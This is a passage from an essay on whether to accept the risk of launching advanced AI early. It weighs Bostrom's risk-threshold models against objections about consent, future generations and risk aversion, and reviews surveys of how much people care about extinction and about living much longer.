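Even if Scheffler is right, his argument bears on the AI gamble less directly than one might expect. A failed launch would kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to find their work pointless, and a successful one would give humanity a future. People could lose heart only beforehand, while waiting for a launch they thought might kill them. But his argument does give a reason to doubt that people's wishes concern only their own lifetimes. The cancer researcher wants there to be patients after her death, although she will never meet them. It would not console her that AI successors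 would inherit the Earth, though it might console a mathematician with an unsolved problem.

Scheffler also casts some doubt on the benefit that supporters of speed hope for. Later in the book, he argues that people's choices matter to them partly because their time is limited, so he doubts that living forever would be good for anyone. A life of 1,400 years would still be limited, but it is long enough to raise the same worry.

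### Children and parents

A more ordinary objection is that people love their children and grandchildren, who have the most years to lose. Bostrom guesses that love for parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out.

Whether concern for relatives favours speed or delay depends on what people want for them. Suppose a woman of 50 has a son of 30 and a mother of 70, and an eighteen-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. An early launch gives each of them an 80% chance of living to see it succeed. After the delay, the son's chance would be 87%, hers 76% and her mother's 34%. If she wants as many of the three as possible to live to see it, she should choose the early launch, with an average of 2.4 survivors instead of just under 2.

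Few people would count quite this way, though. The woman probably expects to bury her mother one day, and would think it far worse if her son died at 30. If she gives his early death enough extra weight, she should prefer the delay.

Bostrom's symmetry also fails for relatives who don't exist yet. A childless man of 25 may already care a good deal about the children he hopes to have, but nobody can wish to hurry for the sake of a grandmother who has already died. Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive now, so it leaves these children out. Häggström objects that it leaves out his own concern for future generations for the same reason.

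### A life of normal length

Giving extra weight to a son's early death is close to the "full cup" view, which puts little value on years beyond about seventy. Bostrom distinguishes the full cup view from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, the fair innings view would presumably give everyone a claim to 500 years, while the full cup view would still put little value on years beyond about seventy.

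The full-cup view greatly lowers the risk a person should accept. If death rates double every eight years, as a rule of thumb has it, a healthy woman of 30 in a rich country can expect to live 37.6 of the 40 years before she turns seventy. A successful launch would raise that to 39.4. If no later years count, she should prefer launching now to never launching only if the risk is below about 5%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. However, if she also expects life to become twice as good, the threshold rises to 52%. A person with a full-cup view can therefore still have a strong reason to gamble, but only if success would make the years before seventy much better, since it would add so few of them.

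Bostrom attributes the view's appeal to the illness and loneliness of old age today, but adds that even now many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them expected them to give up more time than they would. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

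The study is good evidence against the idea that very old people have had enough of life. It is weaker evidence that people want to live for centuries, because a patient can badly want the coming year without wanting a thousand more. And even if Bostrom is right about the value of a long life, the woman of 30 might reasonably think losing the forty years she is counting on would be worse than missing centuries she never expected.

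### Imposing the risk on others

These objections all concern what people want for themselves or others. Someone could want everything AI might bring and still think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives to get it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while the head of an AI company does not ask the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

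Saving five minutes is a very small benefit, so the case needs adjusting to be a useful comparison with AI. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. He may well want the driver to jump. His two healthy children in the back seat have no such need, and it isn't obvious that he may choose for them. Bostrom says that the patient in his surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform that decision whoever has the right to make it. But the passengers' interests in the taxi conflict, which suggests that the question of who may decide is too important to leave until later.

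Häggström admits that the medical rule of informed consent cannot be applied unchanged, because giving everyone on Earth a veto would stop any project that affected many people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore settles for democratic consent, which he thinks would require elections fought mainly over AI risk, with voters who understand it. A majority could still outvote people who do not want to take the risk, and about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen and could not vote.

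He also warns against treating one person's risk threshold as general permission. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his own threshold, which he calls his "Faust parameter", at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. If every new system from every company were allowed a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people impose risks of death on each other all the time. A commuter may run someone over, and anyone who stops to talk may pass on the flu. If such acts are permissible, it cannot always be wrong to risk another person's life, and the argument has to depend on how large the risk is.

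Decker is right that a flat ban on risk would be absurd, but the small size of the risk isn't the only thing that makes driving acceptable. Hansson has proposed that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving more or less meets this test, since most people use the roads, the law restrains dangerous drivers, and victims can claim compensation. Nobody could compensate the victims of an AI that killed everyone. The AI risk is also much larger, since about one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year and even Aaronson's 2% is more than a hundred times as high.

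Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about what counts as a reasonable objection, so they need not all oppose the gamble. Some look at what finally happens to each person, so anyone killed by a risk has a very strong complaint. Others, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), look at each person's prospects beforehand, which makes it easier to justify a vaccine with a small chance of a fatal side effect. Frick's approach could even favour speed. In the example of an eighteen-year delay, waiting would lower a 70-year-old's chance of living past a successful launch by 46 percentage points, while hurrying would lower a 30-year-old's by only 7. The 70-year-old therefore has the larger complaint, unless losing forty ordinary years at 30 counts for much more than losing centuries at 70.

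One LessWrong reader compared the gamble to a lottery. In Bostrom's standard case, the launch goes ahead at an 18.6% risk of killing everyone. His model treats that risk as equal to killing 18.6% of people for certain, so by its logic it would be just as good to pick 1.5 billion people at random, kill them, and give everyone else 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity, yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

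Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to a lottery's unequal outcome as well as to unequal chances. The first answer is reasonable, but if the difference between killing and allowing death matters, a company that launches a dangerous AI looks much more like a killer than a government that delays one and lets people die of old age. Each of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day would then count for less than each death a launch might cause.

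### Fear of risk and concern for the future

Caring about the far future does not necessarily make someone more anxious to avoid extinction. Pettigrew (2022) argues this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, though his argument is not about AI. A donor can support a fund that makes extinction slightly less likely, support one that brings humanity to a peaceful end, or do nothing. If humanity survives, the future will probably be mediocre. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being long and wonderful, and a 1 in 10 million chance of being long and miserable, which Pettigrew counts as being as bad as the wonderful future is good. A donor who maximises expected value should try to prevent extinction, because the wonderful future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

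Pettigrew then makes the donor risk averse, using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory. The donor ranks the outcomes from worst to best. For each outcome, she takes the probability p of getting that outcome or a better one and replaces it with a smaller number, such as p^1.5. The differences between successive numbers become the weights, which gives bad outcomes more weight and good ones less. She is only moderately cautious, in that she would rather be sure of seeing 35 birds on a birdwatching trip than have an even chance of 100 or none. But the wonderful future now has a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so she does best to support the fund that ends humanity.

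Pettigrew does not claim that anyone should do this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or ethics, and he leaves the question open. One philosopher objected that Buchak's theory can't be a good account of ordinary caution, because ordinary people would think it insane to end the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk. Pettigrew replied that they would find it just as odd to let a million people die for a minute increase in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, which maximising expected value can require. The result also depends on his inputs. If art, science and other achievements made the wonderful future more than about two and a half times as valuable as he assumes, this donor would switch to preventing extinction.

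The same caution has the opposite effect in Bostrom's now-or-never model. With a 3% discount rate, it lowers the highest acceptable risk for launching from 44% to 32%, because the worst outcome in that model is that everyone dies. Pettigrew's longtermist thinks some outcomes are worse than extinction, so caution makes her more willing to accept extinction. Pettigrew also doubts that people want humanity to continue whatever happens. He thinks they want it to continue in a way that is good on the whole, so they might fear a miserable future under AI as much as extinction.

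Pettigrew also suggests how to choose for people who disagree. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope, and if their leader falls, all of them will be seriously injured. The leader cannot consult the others, but she knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because anyone who might bring serious harm on a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. He does not give them a veto, and accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations over the objections of a worried minority. On this principle, someone deciding about AI would have to use a lower risk threshold than the average person's, even if most people were happy to gamble.

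People who are not longtermists may still reject the risk because they object to gambling with other people's lives. Either attitude to such gambles can go with either attitude to the far future. Binder's model shows one of the less familiar combinations. It gives weight to humanity's survival, but *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* still concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble. The paper adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

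| | Would impose a serious risk for a large enough benefit | Would not impose it without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Little concern for the far future** | Barnett's argument for people alive today; the 2026 model by Bostrom, though not his overall view | The average person as Häggström imagines her; none of the writers above holds this position |
| **Strong concern for the far future** | Binder's model, at a few per cent; the risk-averse longtermist whom Pettigrew describes, who may even prefer extinction | Häggström himself, who asks for the consent of a solid majority |

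## How much people care about extinction and future generations

When arguing with the critic who raised the case of universal infertility, Barnett asked how anyone could test the claim that people care strongly about humanity's long-term future. Almost every measure he could think of counted against the claim, including household finances, birth rates and an experiment on how people judge human extinction.

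### Almost everyone or everyone

The experiment, reported in Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction ends the human future. Schubert and colleagues replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes and then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. The paper counts people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

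The main study recruited 1,251 British participants through an online panel. Among those who saw the plain version and ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, only 23% found extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 19% when the researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and 37% with 196 Oxford students.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, which the researchers chose because their extinction would hardly affect people. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

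| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Plain version | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of the long run | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British participants | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American participants | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to preventing extinction | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. The results fit this conclusion, but with the reminder the researchers more or less told participants what to think about, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Participants given the wonderful-future version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the quality of the future may not explain the whole increase.

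The sterility version comes closest to testing the infertility case. Nearly half of the British participants thought that going from 80% of people sterile to everyone sterile was worse than going from nobody sterile to 80%. Only 29% of the American participants agreed, and the difference between their responses to this version and the plain version fell just short of statistical significance.

Barnett correctly quoted the paper's statement that people do not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way, but the question sets a very high bar. It compares going from no deaths to 80% of people dying with going from 80% to everyone, and the first kills four times as many people. To call extinction uniquely bad, a person must therefore think that the end of humanity, apart from the deaths of the last 20%, is worse than killing 60% of the world's population, or almost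 five billion people. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would give the same answer as someone who didn't mind it at all.

But even a person exactly at this bar might accept a large gamble. In Bostrom's now-or-never model with a 3% discount rate, her risk threshold is 44% if she cares only about years of life. It falls to 33% if she counts the end of humanity as an extra loss equal to 60% of everyone's remaining years. If she thinks safe AI has only a 30% chance of extending her life, the threshold is 19% without that extra loss and 13% with it. So caring a great deal about extinction makes her more cautious, but how much she expects to gain from AI matters at least as much.

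The wonderful-future version is the most relevant to AI, because supporters of speed describe a similar future. One reply to *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* had argued that people would care more about the long run if someone showed them a utopia and how it depended on their choices. Anyone whom Barnett persuades that AI could bring such a future also learns how much would be lost through extinction. That gives them a reason to prefer a safer launch later, but not to refuse a launch if refusing means that the future never comes.

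The people devoted to preventing extinction were 71 respondents who named it as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. But many of these respondents had probably read Parfit or someone influenced by him, which could have shaped both their answers and their choice of cause.

Barnett also asked how we could know what people would value on reflection. In the British and American studies, participants who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that reflection matters, because people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not show that thinking longer changes anyone's mind.

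### Bad, but not the top priority

When asked simply whether extinction would be bad, most people say yes. In a separate study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans did. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 69% and 66% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese sample said it would be bad. About a fifth to a quarter called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. These studies did not repeat the comparison between a catastrophe that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone.

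Participants thought extinction was bad for several reasons. Most imagined a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive, which would be bad even without considering future generations. But when the researchers offered a list of reasons, the ones participants rated most highly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who die. Some participants may not have thought of progress or duty without the list.

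How high a priority people give to preventing extinction is much less clear. In one American sample, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it and guessed that the world now spends 2%. Yet when another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People seem more willing to call preventing extinction the top priority when they don't have to rank it against other issues.

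People might rank extinction low because they think it unlikely. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. For prevention to come first, the median American said the chance would have to be 30%, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. A 30% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected 2.4 billion deaths, so this threshold is extraordinarily high if it reflects how much people care. But someone can think extinction is far worse than bad schools and still expect a government to do more good by improving schools. In the same sample, 92% thought that some action could reduce the risk "at least slightly", but they may also have thought that nothing would reduce it by much.

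Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that everyone in a city of a million people would die. This comparison lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. But neither exercise led participants to give extinction more priority over issues such as healthcare and education. The training even lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

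The control groups give some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that people's priorities are fairly fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour work against extinction, these groups averaged about +0.5 in the city experiment and −0.7 in the training experiment. Both samples came from the same online panel, two months apart. The preceding questions differed, and something of that kind apparently changed the answers more than either exercise did.

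### Whether new people count

On a strict person-affecting view, creating a happy person does not make the world better. Philosophers often treat this as the intuitive view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary Americans share it. In the study, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how adding one more person would change it. On a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means much better, they gave an average rating of 5.1 to adding an extremely happy person and 3.1 to adding an extremely unhappy one. Participants therefore thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse.

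In a follow-up with 369 participants, people rated adding a happy person at 5.6 for an empty world and 4.7 for a world of ten billion neutral people. One person can hardly change the average happiness of ten billion, so a preference for a high average doesn't easily explain the 4.7 rating. Participants may have assumed that the newcomer would make other people happier, but that can't explain the 5.6 rating, because the empty world has no one else in it. Fewer than 2% said that the question made no sense or that they couldn't answer it.

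Spears, an economist whose work the paper reviews, studied this less directly by describing a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly three-quarters of his participants thought the child's possible suffering and possible happiness were both relevant. Only 15% thought that suffering alone mattered.

Most people are not strictly person-affecting when they judge outcomes. But their views are also far from the reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, in which ten times as many happy lives are ten times as good. Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between two happy civilisations, each lasting millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. The researchers had ruled out overcrowding and shortages, though some participants worried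 about overcrowding anyway. People seem to want a good future with people in it, but don't seem to mind much whether those people fill the galaxy.

People also want the future to be good by a demanding standard. Participants considered a world where some people were extremely happy and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, they said 76% of people would have to be happy for that world to be better than nothing. This may be because torture is more intense than falling in love, the researchers' example of extreme happiness. When the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%. This fits a finding by Schubert and colleagues that people thought extinction was worse if they expected the future to be better. Telling people that survival would lead to a miserable future might therefore weaken their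 objection to extinction, as Pettigrew's argument would suggest.

### One American in four

*Longtermism Beliefs* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) introduces a scale that measures longtermism by asking people to rate their concern for near and distant generations. People who score at least 75 out of 100 for both count as longtermists, and about a quarter of Americans do so, according to Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024). The exact share depends on the cutoff, but it is far larger than the share of people who have heard of longtermism as a philosophy.

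High scorers feel more responsible than other people for humanity's survival and are more likely to support policies that protect future people. *The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), which reports four studies with 4,451 participants, found that they also worry more about climate change and support stronger policies against it. Their concern for distant generations does not seem to come at the expense of people alive now. *Caring for present and future generations alike* examined this question with another 4,032 participants, and the review in *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* reports that longtermists also show more moral concern than others for present-day outsiders.

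One possible explanation is that the scale picks out people who care a lot about everybody. Another is that it picks out people who like to agree with generous statements, which requires no sacrifice in a survey. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) acknowledge that few people give money, volunteer or change careers for the long-term future. A quarter of Americans may hold longtermist beliefs without acting on them much.

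Far more people agree with weaker statements. In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. Most respondents in every country except Latvia, where the figure was 48%, agreed that reforms are needed for the sake of later generations, even if they require some sacrifices today. Agreement was above 70% in every country except Latvia and Lithuania. Age, sex and political leaning made almost no difference.

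The statement does not specify who would make the sacrifices or how large they would be. A respondent thinking of her own grandchildren could agree without caring about anyone born after 2100. Europe was recovering from a financial crisis, so "reform" may have made respondents think of pensions and public debt. In earlier European surveys that asked about protecting the environment for future generations, agreement ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the survey.

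In studies of Americans, people who felt a duty to future generations reported greener habits and more worry about the climate. This sense of duty was clearly linked to how much they gave to charity only after the researchers adjusted for age, income, politics and other differences. Most of these measures are self-reported, so they can't establish how much anyone would give up.

### How quickly concern fades

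Syropoulos and colleagues note that people generally care more about those alive now than about future people, and care less about generations further in the future. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) starts from the same assumption. It describes distant generations as the ultimate outsiders, because we will never know them and they cannot repay or punish us, but says that most people still value their welfare for its own sake.

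Contrary to the usual inference, people who discount future lives steeply can still have reason to mind extinction beyond the deaths it causes. Suppose a woman counts each generation half as much as the one before it. With 25 years to a generation, she gives a life 250 years from now only about a thousandth of the weight of a life today. But if all generations are the same size, the ones after hers count for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which adds up to one. Together they matter to her as much as everyone alive now, so she sees extinction as about twice as bad as the same deaths with a future still to come.

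If she counts each generation only a third as much as the one before, all later generations together still count half as much as the living. She would not find extinction uniquely bad in the plain version of Schubert's question, because later generations would have to count more than 60% as much as the living. Herd's claim that people barely care about possibilities twenty years away requires much steeper discounting. It is hard to believe as a description of people's stated values, because large majorities in Europe support sacrifices for future generations.

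People might also discount future lives because they doubt that anything done now will affect those lives. A donor who would rather save one person today than two in the next century may value the lives equally but doubt that the charity can keep its promise. This doubt matters less for extinction, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would certainly prevent all later generations from existing.

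### Harming some people to help others

The case for speed also includes the claim that most people are not utilitarians, but the word "utilitarian" covers two attitudes. A common psychological questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures them separately. "Impartial beneficence" is concern for overall well-being regardless of whose it is, and "instrumental harm" is willingness to hurt some people to increase overall well-being. A woman who gives most of her income to strangers but would never push anyone in front of a train scores high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm.

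Ordinary people are less impartial than committed altruists. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) found that effective altruists and people known for exceptional altruism score higher than a comparison group on impartial beneficence. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that longtermism is unlikely to become entrenched as long as people remain partial to themselves and those near to them. This is a prediction by philosophers, but its premise that people are partial is hard to dispute.

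People often refuse to cause harm even when they think the outcome would be better. In the best-known example, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Caviola and colleagues use this case to warn that judging one world better than another doesn't commit a person to choosing it. They also describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people imagined a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain. Pressing it would also give someone else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure, or give ten people a minute each. Nobody would press it. When the researchers asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said no number would be enough.

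The result is only suggestive, because the study had just 14 participants and giving strangers pleasure is a weaker reason to cause pain than saving lives would be. Still, Barnett's argument depends on people favouring those alive today and also being willing to endanger some of them to benefit the rest. People with low impartial beneficence probably do favour the living, but a reluctance to inflict harm would make them less likely to accept endangering some of them. The longtermists in the review mentioned above made more utilitarian decisions than other people, so some of those who care most about the future may object least to sacrificing some people for others.

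### Savings, births and nuclear waste

Barnett trusts behaviour more than surveys. He cites research on how people discount the future in their personal finances, where many save too little even for their own retirement. But people who save nothing for old age may still badly want to reach it. They may be short of money or self-control, or expect the state to look after them. If their low savings did show how little they value the future, Barnett would have to discount the benefits of AI as well as the interests of future generations, because people that impatient would place little value on the extra centuries of a 1,400-year life.

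Falling birth rates are also ambiguous evidence of how much people care about future generations. Barnett is right that people put their family's material well-being ahead of having as many descendants as possible, but hardly anyone who cares about posterity wants to maximise its size. Participants in the population experiments preferred a happy civilisation of one billion to one of ten billion, and a couple with the same preference could have one child and still be horrified if humanity died out. Housing costs, contraception and women's careers also influence family size, whatever people think about the long-term future.

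The focus of politics on living people is also weak evidence of what voters value. Future people have no vote, and a minister who spends money on them may lose office before anyone sees the benefit. Rising emissions are weak evidence too, because every country gains from the cuts that others make, so even governments that cared deeply about future generations might do too little. Voters may also underestimate how much other people care. In two American studies by Syropoulos and colleagues, participants guessed on average that only 50% and 57% of Americans consider their duty to future generations when deciding how to live. Low concern probably still plays some part. *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* argues that complete indifference to later generations is rare, but that too little concern for them helps to explain weak climate policy.

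The critic's examples have the same problem. He pointed out that governments typically set climate rules for many decades ahead and expect to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. But a child born today may well be alive in 2100, so a target for that year needn't reflect concern for the unborn. Nuclear waste is better evidence, since nobody alive today will benefit from safe storage three centuries from now, though governments may adopt storage rules to reassure people who currently live near the site.

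He went further and claimed that governments neglect the long term only because they can't predict it, not because they don't care. He argued that extinction is an exception because its long-term effects on a country are easy to predict. His point about extinction is fair, but his explanation of short-sighted policy is too generous to governments, which also neglect costs they can predict quite well, such as the pensions of an ageing population.

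The critic accepts that people's concern for humanity's future is inconsistent and weaker than their concern for the living, so he and Barnett disagree only about how strong it is. None of the behaviour they cite shows how people would weigh that concern against their own health or their parents' lives.

### What survives of the premise

Most people give the future some weight. They call extinction bad, think it good to add happy people to the world, and say they would accept sacrifices for later generations. The claim that they give it little weight by default is much better supported than the claim that they give it none. Around four in five people in the general samples did not find extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and when people have to rank extinction against healthcare and schools, they put it near the bottom. "Little" here means too little to dominate other concerns, because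 answers to Schubert's question don't show whether the weight is small or fairly large.

Many people do give the future more weight when prompted. A short reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and the promise of a wonderful future raised it to two-thirds or more. These prompts changed how bad people thought extinction was, but there is no comparable evidence that prompts change what people want governments to do first. Voters persuaded that extinction is uniquely bad could still prefer shorter hospital queues.

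Even modest concern for humanity's survival can decide whether someone prefers to wait. In the earlier example, an eighteen-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A 50-year-old has an 80% chance of living past a successful launch if it happens early and 76% if it happens late, so on selfish grounds she should narrowly prefer the early launch. But the delay raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points, provided nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. She should therefore prefer to wait if she cares more than two-fifths as much about humanity's survival as about her own. A 70-year-old, whose chances are 80% and 34%, would have to care more than four and a half times as much about humanity's survival as about her own.

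## Whether people want much longer lives, and what they would risk for them

The centuries of life in Bostrom's model can appeal only to people who want to live that long. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The median answer was 90, an age that many people already reach. Only 11% named an age above 100, although the instructions explained what to enter for an age of 200 or more.

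In Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), a telephone survey of 2,012 adults, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Interviewers then described treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they would not.

### Healthy years and youthful years

People may say they don't want much longer lives because they imagine spending the extra years in poor health. Donner, Fortney and colleagues tested this in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016) by asking 1,000 Americans to choose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When only the mind or only the body would stay young, 65% chose 85. When both would, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

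This is the best survey evidence for the accelerationist side, since supporters of speed promise youth rather than a long old age. But other surveys that guarantee good health have found much less enthusiasm. They include Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), a poll of American voters published by a longevity advocacy group, and *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (2026), a door-to-door survey in Singapore by Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues. When YouGov asked people in Britain in 2018 about a world in which science had halted ageing, 40% still did not want to reach 100.

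| Survey | What people were to imagine | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Having a choice; no mention of health | 8,750 US adults | 11% want to live past 100 |
| Pew Research Center, 2013 | Treatments that slow ageing and extend life to at least 120 | 2,012 US adults | 38% would want them |
| Public Policy Polling, 2025 | Good health for themselves and their loved ones | 755 US voters | 17% want to live past 100 |
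| Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024 fieldwork | Optimal physical and mental health forever | 2,003 Singapore adults | 8% want to live past 120 |
| YouGov, 2018 | No ageing, guaranteed good health | British adults | 17% want to live forever |
| Donner and colleagues, 2016 | A youthful mind and body | 1,000 US adults online | 80% want to reach 120 or more |

Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that culture explains why their result differs from that of Donner's team, because earlier research found that people in East Asia want shorter lives than Westerners do. That difference can't explain the British and American polls. The answer options probably matter more. Donner's respondents had no option between 85 and 120, so someone who wanted to live to 100 in good health had to choose a lower or higher age. An offer of "good health" is also weaker than an offer of youth, because someone can be healthy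 at 90 and still be old.

A second sample in the same paper suggests that the promise of health is only part of the explanation. Of 1,500 people who answered through Google Surveys, 74% wanted to live to 120 if their health was guaranteed, and 57% wanted to even if it was not. The 57% is still far above Pew's 38%, presumably because the wording or the respondents differed. A promise of youth makes a long life more attractive, but it remains uncertain whether most people would want to live for centuries.

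### How a modest wish changes the gamble

Someone who wants to live only to 90 has much less reason to gamble on AI than the average person in Bostrom's model. The table gives risk thresholds for choosing between launching now and never launching, for a 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 and a 65-year-old who expects to live to 85. The table assumes that years beyond the desired age are worth nothing to them and that AI makes life longer but no better. The figures in brackets discount future years at 3%.

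| | Wants to reach 90 | Wants to reach 120 | Wants 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 18% (8%) | 47% (20%) | 97% (24%) |
| Aged 65 | 20% (14%) | 64% (44%) | 99% (54%) |

Even the smallest of these figures is a serious risk of death, so someone who wants only a modestly longer life could still accept a dangerous AI programme. But most of the case for accepting an enormous risk depends on extra years beyond what the median American wants.

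People may also put less value on very late years when they think about others. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons compared possible future worlds. They preferred two million people living to 100 over 64 million living to 75, by 69% to 31%. Once lives reached about 150 years, they began to favour more people over still longer lives.

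To accept a risk for much longer lives, people also have to believe such lives are achievable. In 2013, only a quarter of Americans thought the average person would probably or definitely live to 120 by 2050, but 69% expected a cure for most cancers by then. These forecasts predate today's AI and may have changed. A cure for cancer is easier to believe in, but it would add only about three years to average life expectancy. In the simple model, adding three years to a remaining forty justifies a risk of no more than 7%. Counting the relief from illness would raise that figure somewhat.

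### Fairness, crowding and religion

The public's objections in these surveys are mostly about access, resources and health, rather than the boredom that the philosopher Bernard Williams argued an endless life would bring. Pew Research Center (2013) found that two-thirds of Americans expected only the wealthy to get the treatments, while 79% thought they should be available to everyone. Two-thirds also expected longer lives to strain natural resources, and two-thirds thought scientists would offer the treatments before they understood the effects on health. 58% called the treatments fundamentally unnatural. Australians in a survey that Rosenthal and colleagues summarise worried about overpopulation, living longer in poor health, and taking research money from more pressing problems. They also saw benefits, such as having time to do more in life.

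Concerns about fairness weaken the case for the gamble in two ways. A person who expects only the rich to get the treatments has less to gain from a launch, but would still die with everyone else if it failed. She may also object to the unfairness even if she could afford them.

Some people want shorter lives because they fear what old age will be like. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 survey of 1,500 Japanese people, whose average desired lifespan was 77, well below the country's life expectancy. People who wanted shorter lives tended to be anxious about old age, short of money, ill or isolated. Some of them might change their minds if AI gave them financial security and company in old age as well as better medicine.

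In the 2013 Pew survey, people who believed in life after death were about as likely to want the treatments (39%) as those who did not (37%). The figure was also 39% among Americans with no religious affiliation. Support varied more among Protestant groups. Only 28% of white evangelicals wanted the treatments, and 22% of those who attended services every week, compared with 47% of Black Protestants. In the whole sample, people who attended services occasionally were the most likely to want the treatments (45%), followed by those who seldom or never went (36%) and those who went weekly (33%).

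### Measuring what people would give up

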